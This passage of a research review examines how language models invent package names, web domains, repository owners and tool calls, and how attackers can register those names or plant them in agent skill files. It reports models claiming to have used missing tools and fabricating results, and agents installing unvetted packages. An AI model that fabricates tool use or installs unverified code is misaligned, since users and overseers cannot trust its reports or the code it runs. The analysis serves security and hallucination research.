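`react-codeshift` has a much clearer link to a model. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to a single change to a public GitHub repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 "skills" (text files of instructions for coding agents) written by a language model. At least two included commands beginning `npx react-codeshift`. npx downloads an npm package if necessary and then runs it, but no package of that name existed. The model had apparently blended `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real tools for rewriting code automatically.

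Other developers copied the files without checking the command. About 100 copies of the repository kept the skill in its original place, one person put it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories mentioned it.

Eriksen published a harmless placeholder and recorded about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Packages under previously unused names usually get 60 to 100 downloads from mirrors and scanners on the first day and none after that, so Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents running the command. That is plausible, but the counts do not show who or what downloaded the package, and a few of the twelve later downloads could have come from curious people. Nobody was harmed, but an attacker who had registered the name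 first could have run code on any machine where an agent followed the skill.

The model that wrote the skill invented the name on its own, and agents that later followed the skill only copied it. An attacker can also plant a malicious package's name in a skill or a rules file (standing instructions for a coding agent). In that case the model invents nothing, so measurements of invented names would not detect the attack.

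### Web addresses that models made up

Attackers can register invented web domains as well as invented packages. *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 study by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked two small models from 2025 for web addresses belonging to 913 well-known brands. The 685,339 prompts produced 2.1 million different addresses, 37% of which led nowhere. A program wrote the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise, so the 37% is not an error rate for everyday use. One prompt asked for the administrative dashboard for a postal marketplace's campaigns.

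Unit 42's main figure is about 250,000 invented domains that anyone could register, but this conflicts with its breakdown of the addresses that led nowhere. In that breakdown, only 10.8% of the addresses, or about 88,000, had an unregistered domain. The others were nonexistent pages or subdomains of registered domains. Since 88,000 addresses cannot contain 250,000 different domains, either the main figure is too high or Unit 42 used the categories inconsistently.

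Only a site's owner can create a missing page on it, and the owner may decide to do so. In July 2025, Adrian Holovaty of the sheet-music service Soundslice described how the company similarly built a feature that ChatGPT had wrongly attributed to it. ChatGPT had been directing people to Soundslice to play guitar tablature written as plain text, which the service could not do. Soundslice noticed the problem when users uploaded screenshots of their ChatGPT conversations.

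Unit 42 kept a watchlist of the unregistered domains and found several that criminals later used. On 8 March 2026, both models produced addresses on a domain that resembled a national postal service's online marketplace. Someone registered it 23 days later and set up a phishing site there. In another case, someone registered a domain similar to a postal service's name after 51 days and used it to distribute a malicious Android app.

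Models and criminals chose some of the same names in these cases, but the criminals may not have got them from a model. Phishers have long combined a brand with words like "login" or "business". The marketplace attacker used an AI coding assistant to build the phishing site, but Unit 42 does not show that the assistant suggested the domain. In another case, involving a bank in the United Arab Emirates, the attacker registered the domain 11 months before the study's models produced it.

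A fair test would compare how often people register domains on the watchlist with how often they register equally plausible domains that no model produced. Unit 42 does not make this comparison or report how many domains on the watchlist were eventually registered. The phishing sites were real, but Unit 42 does not identify any victim who reached one through a model's answer.

### Unclaimed names in companies' own files

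An `llms.txt` file gives AI systems a summary of a website and links to its important pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found 584,107 of them, two thirds of which came from a plugin. Software companies also use them to give coding agents instructions, including install commands.

*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes how an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 of the sites, about 2%, a file on the site referred to a package or web domain that nobody had registered. The start-up registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted its server when run. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen followed. The packages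 also recorded which programs had started each installation. These included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

This is the best evidence that agents install packages under previously unclaimed names in ordinary work, because the packages recorded which programs installed them as well as the number of downloads. It is weaker evidence that agents invent the names, since TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* attributes the problem to hallucinated, outdated and incorrect documentation without saying how common each cause is. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, described the danger as someone claiming a name after its original owner had abandoned it. People also publish commands for packages that never existed. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following a database library's documentation in July 2025 and finding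 a command for a package that was not on npm.

Ahrefs, a company that sells web analytics, found that 97% of the `llms.txt` files on its customers' sites received no visits in May 2026. But Claude Code was the second most frequent visitor among the AI tools Ahrefs could identify, so the few files that are visited can reach coding agents.

The cases document different parts of the attack:

| Case | Did a model invent the name? | Who registered it? | What harm did it cause? |
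|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli` | Yes, repeatedly | A researcher | None |
| PhantomRaven | No published evidence | An author who claims to be a researcher | Collected data from developers' machines |
| `react-codeshift` | Almost certainly | A researcher | None |
| Brand domains | Yes, but attackers may have chosen the same names independently | Phishers, among others | Phishing sites, with no victim traced to a model's answer |
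| Names in `llms.txt` files | Some, possibly | Researchers | Ran test code inside companies |

### How often people register invented names

Individual cases cannot show how often people register invented names, because names that stay unclaimed go unreported. Churilov provides the best measurement so far. Of the 2,282 names that did not exist when the five models produced them in April 2026, 25 (1.1%) had been registered by 7 November. If the names were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 0.7% and 1.6%.

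The study also tested whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. On 30 April, Churilov accidentally published the list of names shared by all five models. The other names had never been published, which created a natural experiment. Before checking any registrations, Churilov wrote down which groups to compare and how.

The main comparison was between published names and unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched by frequency and length. Nobody had registered any of the 87 published names, while 2 of the 101 unpublished ones had been registered. Including the names without a match, people had registered 1 of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group.

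The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If each published name has a probability *p* of being registered within six months, the probability that none of the 87 is registered is

$$(1-p)^{87}$$

This is 42% if *p* is 1%, 17% if *p* is 2%, and 7% if *p* is 3%. Publication could therefore have doubled or tripled the rate without any sign in the data. With *p* at 10%, the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000, so the data would almost certainly have shown a very large effect. Churilov calculates that the study could reliably detect only an increase from 1% to about 10.5%. Few people may also have seen the list, since one public archive containing it had only 20 downloads.

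The study also lacks a comparison with plausible names that no model invented. npm has about 4.2 million packages and PyPI about 857,000, and developers constantly add more. Some will choose a name that a model also invented by coincidence, so the 25 registrations do not show that anyone was using models to find names.

Of the 25 packages, one contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and the publisher of one of them said it was there to reserve the name. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so between 1 and 23 of the 25 could have been malicious.

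### Names that had already carried malware

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously belonged to malicious packages. Thirteen were on npm, which had already replaced all 13 packages with harmless placeholders. The other ten were on PyPI, which had removed the packages.

An attacker cannot register the npm names, because npm still holds them. It therefore seems doubtful that they are natural targets for slopsquatting, as Churilov says such names are. PyPI also has a list of prohibited names, but Churilov does not say whether it includes these ten.

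It is also unclear why the models and the earlier publishers chose the same names. An attacker may have taken a name from an older model, or the attacker and the model may have both come up with the same obvious variation of a real package's name. A model could also have learned a name from a report about the malware. Some of the publishers may have been researchers. Churilov used the OSV database to identify malware, and according to OpenSourceMalware, bug bounty researchers accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to that database between October 2024 and January 2025.

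### Why the two rates do not give the risk of infection

It is tempting to estimate the danger by multiplying how often models invent names by how often people register them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.63% of package mentions were invented, and multiplying by 1.1% gives about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 mentions. But that is not the risk of infection, which has to be calculated separately for each name. The expected number of malicious installations per request is

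$$R=\sum_i m_i\,q_i\,b_i$$

where *m* is the probability that the model mentions name *i* in its reply, *q* is the probability that the user or agent then installs it, and *b* is the probability that a malicious package is available under that name at the time. The simple multiplication leaves out *q* altogether and treats every registered package as malicious.

It also leaves out how often each name appears. Suppose a model invents 51 names, mentioning one of them 50 times and each of the others once, for a total of 100 mentions. An attacker registers a single name, or about 2% of the 51. If it is one of the rare names, 1% of the mentions now point to the attacker's package, but if it is the common one, 50% do. An attacker who collects names from models would choose the common one, so an average over all names can greatly underestimate the danger from a deliberate attack.

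The measured invention rate also leaves out some dangerous names, because checkers treat a name as real once an attacker has registered it. For this reason, Churilov's rate excludes the 13 npm names with a history of malware.

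## Why models learn to invent names from text

Pretraining is enough to make a model invent names. The clearest evidence comes from base models, which have had no later training. In tests by Maninger and colleagues, the base models Code Llama, StarCoder2 and CodeT5+ invented between 15% and 39% of the web addresses they chose. It is harder to say how much pretraining contributes to the errors of today's coding assistants, because their models also undergo post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

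### How a naming convention fills a gap

A language model writes a name one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The probability of a whole name is the product of these steps:

$$P(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Pretraining makes the names in the training text more probable, along with the patterns those names share. If a package's exact name appears in the text often enough, it is usually the model's most likely answer. Otherwise, the model still follows the patterns and produces a name that looks right, without checking it against a list of real packages.

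Churilov gives an example from Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompt asked for JavaScript code for tracing and metrics on a server, and the reply imported three packages from the monitoring toolkit OpenTelemetry:

- `@opentelemetry/sdk-metrics`, which exists
- `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`, which exists
- `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which does not exist

Like the name above it, the invented name consists of "exporter", then the kind of data, then the destination. OpenTelemetry does have a package for Jaeger, a program for viewing traces, but it is called `@opentelemetry/exporter-jaeger`, without the kind of data. The model applied a pattern that this package doesn't follow. npm has 170 packages under `@opentelemetry`, so the training text probably contains the pattern far more often than this one name.

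In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote `@js-bits/coverage-istanbul-loader`. The part after the slash is the name of a real tool, but the model filled in the wrong publisher prefix. The correct prefix is `@jsdevtools`.

Conventions also help models get names right. A model that has learned how OpenTelemetry names its packages can often guess a name it has rarely seen, and a correct guess looks no different from a wrong one.

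### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show mathematically why a base model should make errors even if its training text contains none. Any model can be used to classify answers, by counting an answer as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The paper proves that a model's error rate when writing answers is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying them, on a test where half the answers are valid and half are random errors. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows rules they can learn, which lets them classify spellings well. But no rule predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model that has never seen it cannot tell the right date from the other 364.

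For facts with no pattern at all, the error rate depends on how many of them appear only once in the training text. Suppose the text contains ten statements, each naming the Python package for a task:

| Task | Package | Number of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | `requests` | 4 |
| Data tables | `pandas` | 3 |
| Serial ports | `pyserial` | 1 |
| Tables in PDF files | `tabula-py` | 1 |
| YAML files | `PyYAML` | 1 |

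Three of the ten statements concern a task that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 30%. The model can memorize the packages for these three tasks, so it won't necessarily get them wrong. The singleton rate is useful for estimating how much the text leaves out. If 30% of the statements so far were about tasks that appear only once, then roughly 30% of future questions will probably be about tasks the text never mentioned. This method goes back to Alan Turing.

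Kalai and Vempala proved an early version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers. The newer theorem covers both. With probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err}\;\ge\; \text{sr}-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training statements, and *m* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration by comparing how often the model gives its high-probability answers with how often those answers occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because correcting any mismatch is an easy way to predict the text better.

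With ten statements, the third term is far larger than 1 and the theorem predicts nothing. With 100 million statements, the same singleton rate, at least 1,000 plausible wrong names per task and perfect calibration, the result is

$$0.30-0.002-0.015-0\approx 0.28$$

The model would then answer at least 28% of the questions wrongly. With only one million statements, the minimum falls to 18%. Wrong answers can include real packages that do something else, so the rate of invented names could be lower.

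A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, because its answers wouldn't match the training text. Source code has especially few examples of abstaining, since an import statement has to contain a name.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The correct answer to each question is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
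- The training text contains no errors.
- Users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains.

Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher still if any of the last three assumptions fails. The third clearly fails for packages, because the invented name `react-codeshift` spread to more than 200 public repositories, and a model trained on those files could learn it as if it were real.

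The first assumption is a bigger problem, because package names are not random. A model that has learned naming conventions can name some packages correctly without having seen them, so its error rate could be well below the singleton rate. The theorem therefore explains why missing facts lead to errors better than it predicts how often models invent packages.

It also does little to explain errors on well-known names. A revised version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), discusses references to books and articles. Most publications appear many times in the training text, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. The same may apply to `huggingface-cli`, which models recommended even though the real package,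 `huggingface_hub`, appears very often in public code.

### Why guessing survives later training

The theorem applies only to calibrated models, and post-training can change a model's calibration. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to how developers score models.

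Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, guessing pays only when

$$p-(1-p)L>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of one point, the model should guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of nine points, the threshold is 90%.

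Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, a set of real software problems in which a patch either passes the tests or fails. An agent that reports it cannot find the right package scores zero, the same as an agent that installs the wrong one, so guessing a name with even a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score.

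Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four models, using 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. With GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% (calculated from the published scores). It also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank GPT-5 lower with the safeguard than without it.

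This shows that the usual scores favor guessing, but not how much those scores influence developers' choices in post-training. The test also included no package names. A coding agent can look a name up instead of guessing or abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search doesn't settle the question.

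### Six models without a search tool

Tests by Spira and colleagues show that models make far more errors when they lack a fact. They asked six models to "print a shell command to clone" each of 15 GitHub repositories, 100 times per repository, and the models had to supply the repository's owner from memory. The overall error rate was 0.9% for the five repositories from 2013 to 2018 and 92.4% for the ten from 2025, as broken down in the table.

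| Repository | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five old repositories, average | 1.8% | 3.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| `ui-tars-desktop` (January 2025) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| `Archon` (February 2025) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| `VoxCPM` (September 2025) | 100% | 100% | 99% | 55% | 65% | 23% |
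| Each of the other seven recent repositories | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models could clearly write a clone command, because the same request worked for the old repositories. The difference was that their training text could include who owned an old repository, but not who owned one created after the training cutoff, the date when that text ends.

Only 0.2% of the replies about recent repositories contained no address, though some used an obvious placeholder such as `username` as the owner. On average, a model gave 29.7 different addresses for a recent repository and 1.4 for an old one, as one would expect if it was guessing about the recent ones. But for 12 of the 60 combinations of model and recent repository, at least 90% of the replies gave the same address, so a model that answers consistently may still be guessing.

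The wrong owner names often followed conventions. All six models sometimes used the repository's name as the owner, which is correct for projects such as `numpy/numpy` and `django/django`. The two GPT models did this in almost half their answers, and the Claude models in 10% to 16%. Other answers named a real but unrelated owner that seemed to fit the subject, such as `microsoft` for `DeepTutor` or `facebookresearch` for `Kronos`.

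Spira and colleagues report that models identified an owner correctly only if the repository was older than the model's training cutoff. `VoxCPM`, a speech model, looks like an exception. Its repository dates from September 2025, the same month Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet Sonnet named the right owner, OpenBMB, in 35% of its answers. OpenBMB had already released a family of models called MiniCPM, so the letters "CPM" were a strong hint. If this explanation is right, Sonnet was guessing from a naming pattern here too, and the guess happened to be correct.

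The old repositories were also much more popular, each with more than 180,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a repository's age from that of its popularity. Both affect how often its address appears in the training text, so missing knowledge remains the best explanation. Jain and colleagues likewise found many more errors on cloud functions that were rare in public code. But the 0.9% error rate probably doesn't apply to obscure old repositories.

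The results for `Archon` show that popularity alone doesn't determine the outcome either. Opus 4.5 always named the right owner and the other five models never did, although the repository was equally popular in every test. Opus may have been trained on more recent text or retained more from the same text.

### Names that several models invent

If invented names come from pretraining, models that learn from similar text should invent some of the same names. Churilov measured this with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of names on both models' lists by the number on at least one of them:

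$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest similarity, 0.34, sharing 344 of 1,005 names. The average similarity across all ten pairs was 0.22. At that average, two models with lists of equal length would share about 36% of their invented names.

The 104 names that all five models invented make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363, adding up Churilov's counts for each model). This is partly expected, because a name that models produce often is more likely to appear on all five lists. Still, models from four different companies have a large share of these errors in common.

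It is hard to judge whether an overlap of 0.22 is high, because with only one reply per prompt, even two runs of the same model would produce different lists. Comparing two such runs would show how much overlap is possible.

Churilov offers two explanations for why different models invent the same package names. The first is shared training text, such as tutorials that call a package by an informal name or by its module name, and the second is that models extend a naming convention too far. Churilov's example of the second is `@ember/service`, a module inside the main package of the web framework Ember, so the name is an error only when someone tries to install it as a separate package. But the example fits the first explanation at least as well, because the models could have copied the name directly from ordinary Ember code such as `import Service from '@ember/service'`.

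If a model's training data is public, a researcher could test the explanations by searching that data for the invented names. A name that appears there could have been copied, while one that doesn't must have come from somewhere else, such as a naming convention or the prompt.

The prompts may also explain some of the overlap, because all five models answered the same questions. If a question uses an informal name for a library, several models may turn it into the same package name. Checking how many of the 104 names appear in the prompts would show how much this matters.

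### What post-trained models cannot show

Errors shared across models are consistent with a pretraining explanation, but post-training could also produce them, since different companies may use similar methods and examples at that stage. Spira and colleagues call the models they tested "foundational", and they removed the search tools and the coding assistant, but they used the companies' public services, which provide post-trained models. Churilov's five models had also been post-trained.

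Two models from the same company, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a similarity of only 0.18, below the average for all pairs. This is evidence against the idea that each company's post-training determines which names its models invent. But the two models probably share much of their pretraining text too, so the low overlap also weakens the simplest version of the pretraining explanation.

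When a model doesn't know who owns a repository, post-training may influence which wrong name it gives. In the clone tests, Claude Opus 4.5 named `anthropics`, its developer's GitHub account, as the owner of `vibe-kanban` in all 100 replies and of `pageindex` in 96. Anthropic trains its models to know who made them, which could make that name more likely. Pretraining could also explain the choice, since text from 2025 about coding tools often mentions Anthropic.

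A more direct test is to compare one model before and after post-training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce such a comparison from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Post-training can therefore change how a model handles uncertainty. The comparison does not test whether the model would invent more package names, because every question came with four possible answers.

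Comparing how often a model invents package names before and after post-training would require prompts that both versions can handle. A base model may not follow an instruction, so unfinished lines of code, such as an import statement or a call to a library, would suit both. The comparison would also need to count refusals separately. In the tests by Maninger and colleagues, the difference between GPT-4o and the base models can't be attributed to post-training alone, because GPT-4o also differed in size and training text. Even a good before-and-after comparison would measure only the combined effect of post-training. Separating the effects of its parts would require training runs that differ in only one respect.

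## What reinforcement learning adds

*The Reasoning Trap* reports two runs that used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, to use tools. In one run, the model had to write out its reasoning before each tool call. In the other, it called tools directly. The researchers tested the model before and after training on requests that required a tool it did not have. It pretended to have the tool or made up an answer in 34.8% of cases before training, 41.4% after training without written reasoning, and 90.2% after training with it.

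How much these numbers reveal about coding agents depends on what the training rewarded and what the test counted.

### What the training rewarded

Both runs used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models. In each round, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a reward that usually depends on whether the final answer is right. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

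In one common version, the score for attempt *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\epsilon}$$

where *r* is the reward for that attempt, *r̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. GRPO also limits the size of each adjustment and penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task. Two reach the right answer and earn 1. The third gives a wrong answer, and the fourth stops and reports that it has no suitable tool, so both earn 0. GRPO subtracts the mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Both are 0.5 here, so the successful attempts score about +1 and the other two about −1. GRPO therefore discourages reporting a missing tool as much as giving a wrong answer. If a successful attempt began by calling a nonexistent function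 and then recovered, GRPO encourages that call too, because every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same score.

The penalty for the report is fair if the model had the right tool, but the training tasks never included a case where it didn't, so giving up never earned a reward. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive against giving up in most of the benchmarks they examined. The training tasks came from ReCall, a framework for teaching models to use tools. Chen, Sun and colleagues explain in *ReCall stands for Reasoning with Tool Call* that another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote a separate Python environment for each task. One simulates a small lending library, where the agent has to work out which books a member can renew.

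### What the test counted

To build their test, SimpleToolHalluBench, the researchers started with 349 tools from an existing collection and had GPT-4o write two requests for each. Human reviewers then removed requests that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge, which left 296 tools.

In the no-tool setting, the system prompt tells the model only that it is a helpful assistant. According to the appendix of *The Reasoning Trap*, the user's request names the missing tool. One request asks the model to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant with `get_restaurant_address`. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the tool and made up the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". Because the user supplies the tool's name, a high score in this setting shows that a model pretends to have tools, not that it makes up their names.

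In the other setting, where the model has one irrelevant tool, the request doesn't name the tool it needs. Inventing a tool and misusing the irrelevant one both count as hallucinations. The system prompt explains how to call functions and mark the final answer, but not what to do when no function fits.

DeepSeek-R1 judged the replies. It counted a reply as a hallucination if the model called a missing tool, claimed it existed or tried to create it. It also counted any direct answer to the request, because the model had no way to get the answer without the tool. Such an answer is a mistake, but it doesn't involve an invented tool. The researchers checked some verdicts by hand and report that the vast majority were right, but give no percentage.

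### Two runs with different amounts of learning

The reward in the table is the model's average score on tasks of the kind used in training.

| Model | Hallucinations, no tool | Hallucinations, irrelevant tool | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The model trained to reason also became better at using tools it did have. Its score on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell only slightly, from 62.4% to 59.8% and from 60.8% to 59.4%. The hallucinations are therefore unlikely to be explained by the model becoming worse at following instructions in general.

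SimpleToolHalluBench does not test whether models add invented arguments when calling real tools. The better leaderboard score suggests that calls to real tools improved overall, so training could have reduced invented arguments while making the model more likely to act as if it had a missing tool.

The researchers conclude that the written reasoning is more closely linked to the increase than reinforcement learning in general, since the two runs used the same data, reward function and settings. But the runs did not produce the same amount of learning. The reward rose by 0.23 with reasoning and by only 0.06 without it. If hallucinations increase in proportion to the reward gained, the direct run's increase of 6.6 percentage points would have been much larger had that model learned as much:

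$$6.6\times\frac{0.23}{0.06}\approx 25$$

This would put the no-tool rate at about 60%, compared with the 90.2% measured for the reasoning run. The same calculation gives about 89% for the irrelevant tool, compared with 100%. These estimates are rough because nobody has shown that the relationship is proportional, and a gain as small as 0.06 is sensitive to rounding. They still suggest that the difference in learning could account for much of the gap.

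The 6.6-point increase in the direct run is also uncertain. With 296 requests, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two sets of answers were independent. The jump to 90.2% is far too large to be explained that way, but the table has only one result for each kind of training, so it doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary.

A fairer comparison would use models with the same reward. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 100 steps during the reasoning run of about 1,200 steps. They could check whether the copy with reward closest to 0.28 already hallucinated much more often than the directly trained model. If it did, the reasoning itself would be the likelier cause. If it didn't, the original result would still matter to developers, because they normally keep training a model as long as its reward improves.

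The first version of the paper, from October 2025, claimed a causal relationship between reasoning and hallucination. The abstract and conclusion of the peer-reviewed version, from July 2026, mostly describe an association, which fits the evidence better.

### An increase after training without tools

A model might also learn to call missing tools because its training environment returned plausible results for them. This is unlikely to have happened in ReCall. According to the project's documentation, Agent-RL's *ReCall* (2025), its tools are Python functions run in a sandbox, and Python normally raises a `NameError` when a program calls an undefined function. The documentation does not specify whether the agent sees that error, and *The Reasoning Trap* did not vary how the environment responded to invalid calls.

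The next experiment used GRPO to train the same original model for about 400 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with no tool environment. As the model's accuracy improved, it hallucinated more often in both settings of SimpleToolHalluBench. So neither overfitting to tool-use tasks nor an environment that accepted invalid calls can fully explain the increase.

The researchers believe that training in reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible content. A narrower explanation is that the model learned always to give an answer because every GSM8K problem has one. The judge counted direct answers as hallucinations, so such a model would do worse on the test even if it never called an extra tool. Counting direct answers and invented calls separately would show which increased.

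Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often models abstained before and after reinforcement learning. They trained four small models on competition mathematics with Proximal Policy Optimization, a method closely related to GRPO, and tested them on problems that lacked essential information. For example, a problem might give the average of the numbers left on a blackboard but not how many there were. They instructed each model to answer "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so for 30% of one set of unanswerable problems before training, but only 8% afterwards. The other three models also abstained less often.

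These problems involved no tools or package names, but the results support the idea that a model can lose the habit of abstaining when every training problem has an answer. That loss would also make it do worse on SimpleToolHalluBench.

*The Reasoning Trap* also looks for a cause inside the model by comparing its internal activity before and after the mathematics training, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 for tool requests in the early and middle layers. The researchers interpret this drop as collateral damage to how the model represents tools. But they did not test a third, unrelated topic, so any unfamiliar kind of request might have shown the same change.

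Their results for the tool-trained model also fit this explanation poorly. Similarity in its early layers fell only to about 0.86 to 0.88, and by nearly the same amount for mathematics as for tool tasks, yet this model hallucinated in 90.2% of no-tool cases. The two results aren't fully comparable because the tool requests came from different datasets, but they don't show that damage specific to tools causes the hallucinations.

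### Larger models and thinking modes

The researchers also compared ordinary versions of existing models with versions that reason at length. Each cell in the table shows the ordinary version's hallucination rate, followed by the reasoning version's.

| Models compared | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8%, 74.3% | 54.7%, 78.7% |
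| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5%, 96.3% | 99.7%, 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1%, 5.4% | 36.2%, 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1%, 8.8% | 46.6%, 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, Instruct and Thinking | 3.4%, 29.4% | 24.0%, 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct and Thinking | 3.7%, 6.1% | 23.3%, 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8%, 17.6% | 33.8%, 42.6% |
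| Kimi K2, Instruct and Thinking | 1.0%, 4.4% | 15.5%, 21.3% |

The reasoning version did worse in all 16 comparisons. Some of the differences are tiny. For example, turning on thinking in Qwen3-8B added only about four hallucinations among the 296 no-tool replies. But it would be surprising if every comparison went the same way by chance alone.

The two distilled models learned through supervised fine-tuning to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written answers. Their high rates suggest that a model can pick up this behavior from examples, without any reinforcement learning of its own. The Qwen comparison is less direct than it looks, because DeepSeek built its distilled version from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, so the two models in that row differed even before distillation.

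Thinking mode gives a cleaner test because turning it on doesn't change the model's weights. Any increase must come from what happens while the model answers, such as the extra text it writes or a difference in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, thinking raised the rate by about 20 percentage points when the model had an irrelevant tool. Reading a tool's description and planning how to use it may make the model more likely to call a tool that doesn't fit. This would raise the rate without the model inventing any names.

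The differences between model families are often larger than the effect of reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking hallucinated in 4.4% of no-tool cases, compared with 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before its extra training. A reasoning model can have a low rate, and the 90.2% from one small model is a poor estimate for commercial systems. We can't tell from this comparison why Kimi's rate was lower, because the two models differ in size, training data and the rest of their post-training.

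DeepSeek-R1 also scored its own replies and those of the models trained to imitate it. The true differences in those rows would be larger if it scored its own style too leniently, and smaller if it scored it too strictly. Using a second judge model from another company would help rule out this bias.

Song and colleagues cite OpenAI's own system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones. This gives some support for a general link between reasoning and hallucination, but a higher rate of false answers does not show how often a model calls tools that do not exist.

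### Training models to admit that a tool is missing

Telling the model not to use missing tools had little effect. *The Reasoning Trap* added this rule to the system prompt of the model trained to reason first, and that model's no-tool rate fell from 90.2% to 87.5%.

Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable, worked better. When a tool was missing, the preferred answer was a statement that it was missing, and the rejected one contained an invented call and result. When the tool was available, the preferred answer contained a call to it and the rejected one was a refusal, so the model couldn't do well by refusing everything.

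This training reduced the no-tool rate to 55.8% and the irrelevant-tool rate from 100% to 71.4%, but the reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34. It undid about 62% of the earlier increase in no-tool hallucinations and about half of the gain in reward. The model still hallucinated more often than before reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes the model less useful, but results from a single set of preference data can't establish that.

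Song and colleagues got better results by changing the reinforcement learning itself. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for declining to answer those. Each cell in the table gives the result of training without unanswerable problems, then with them.

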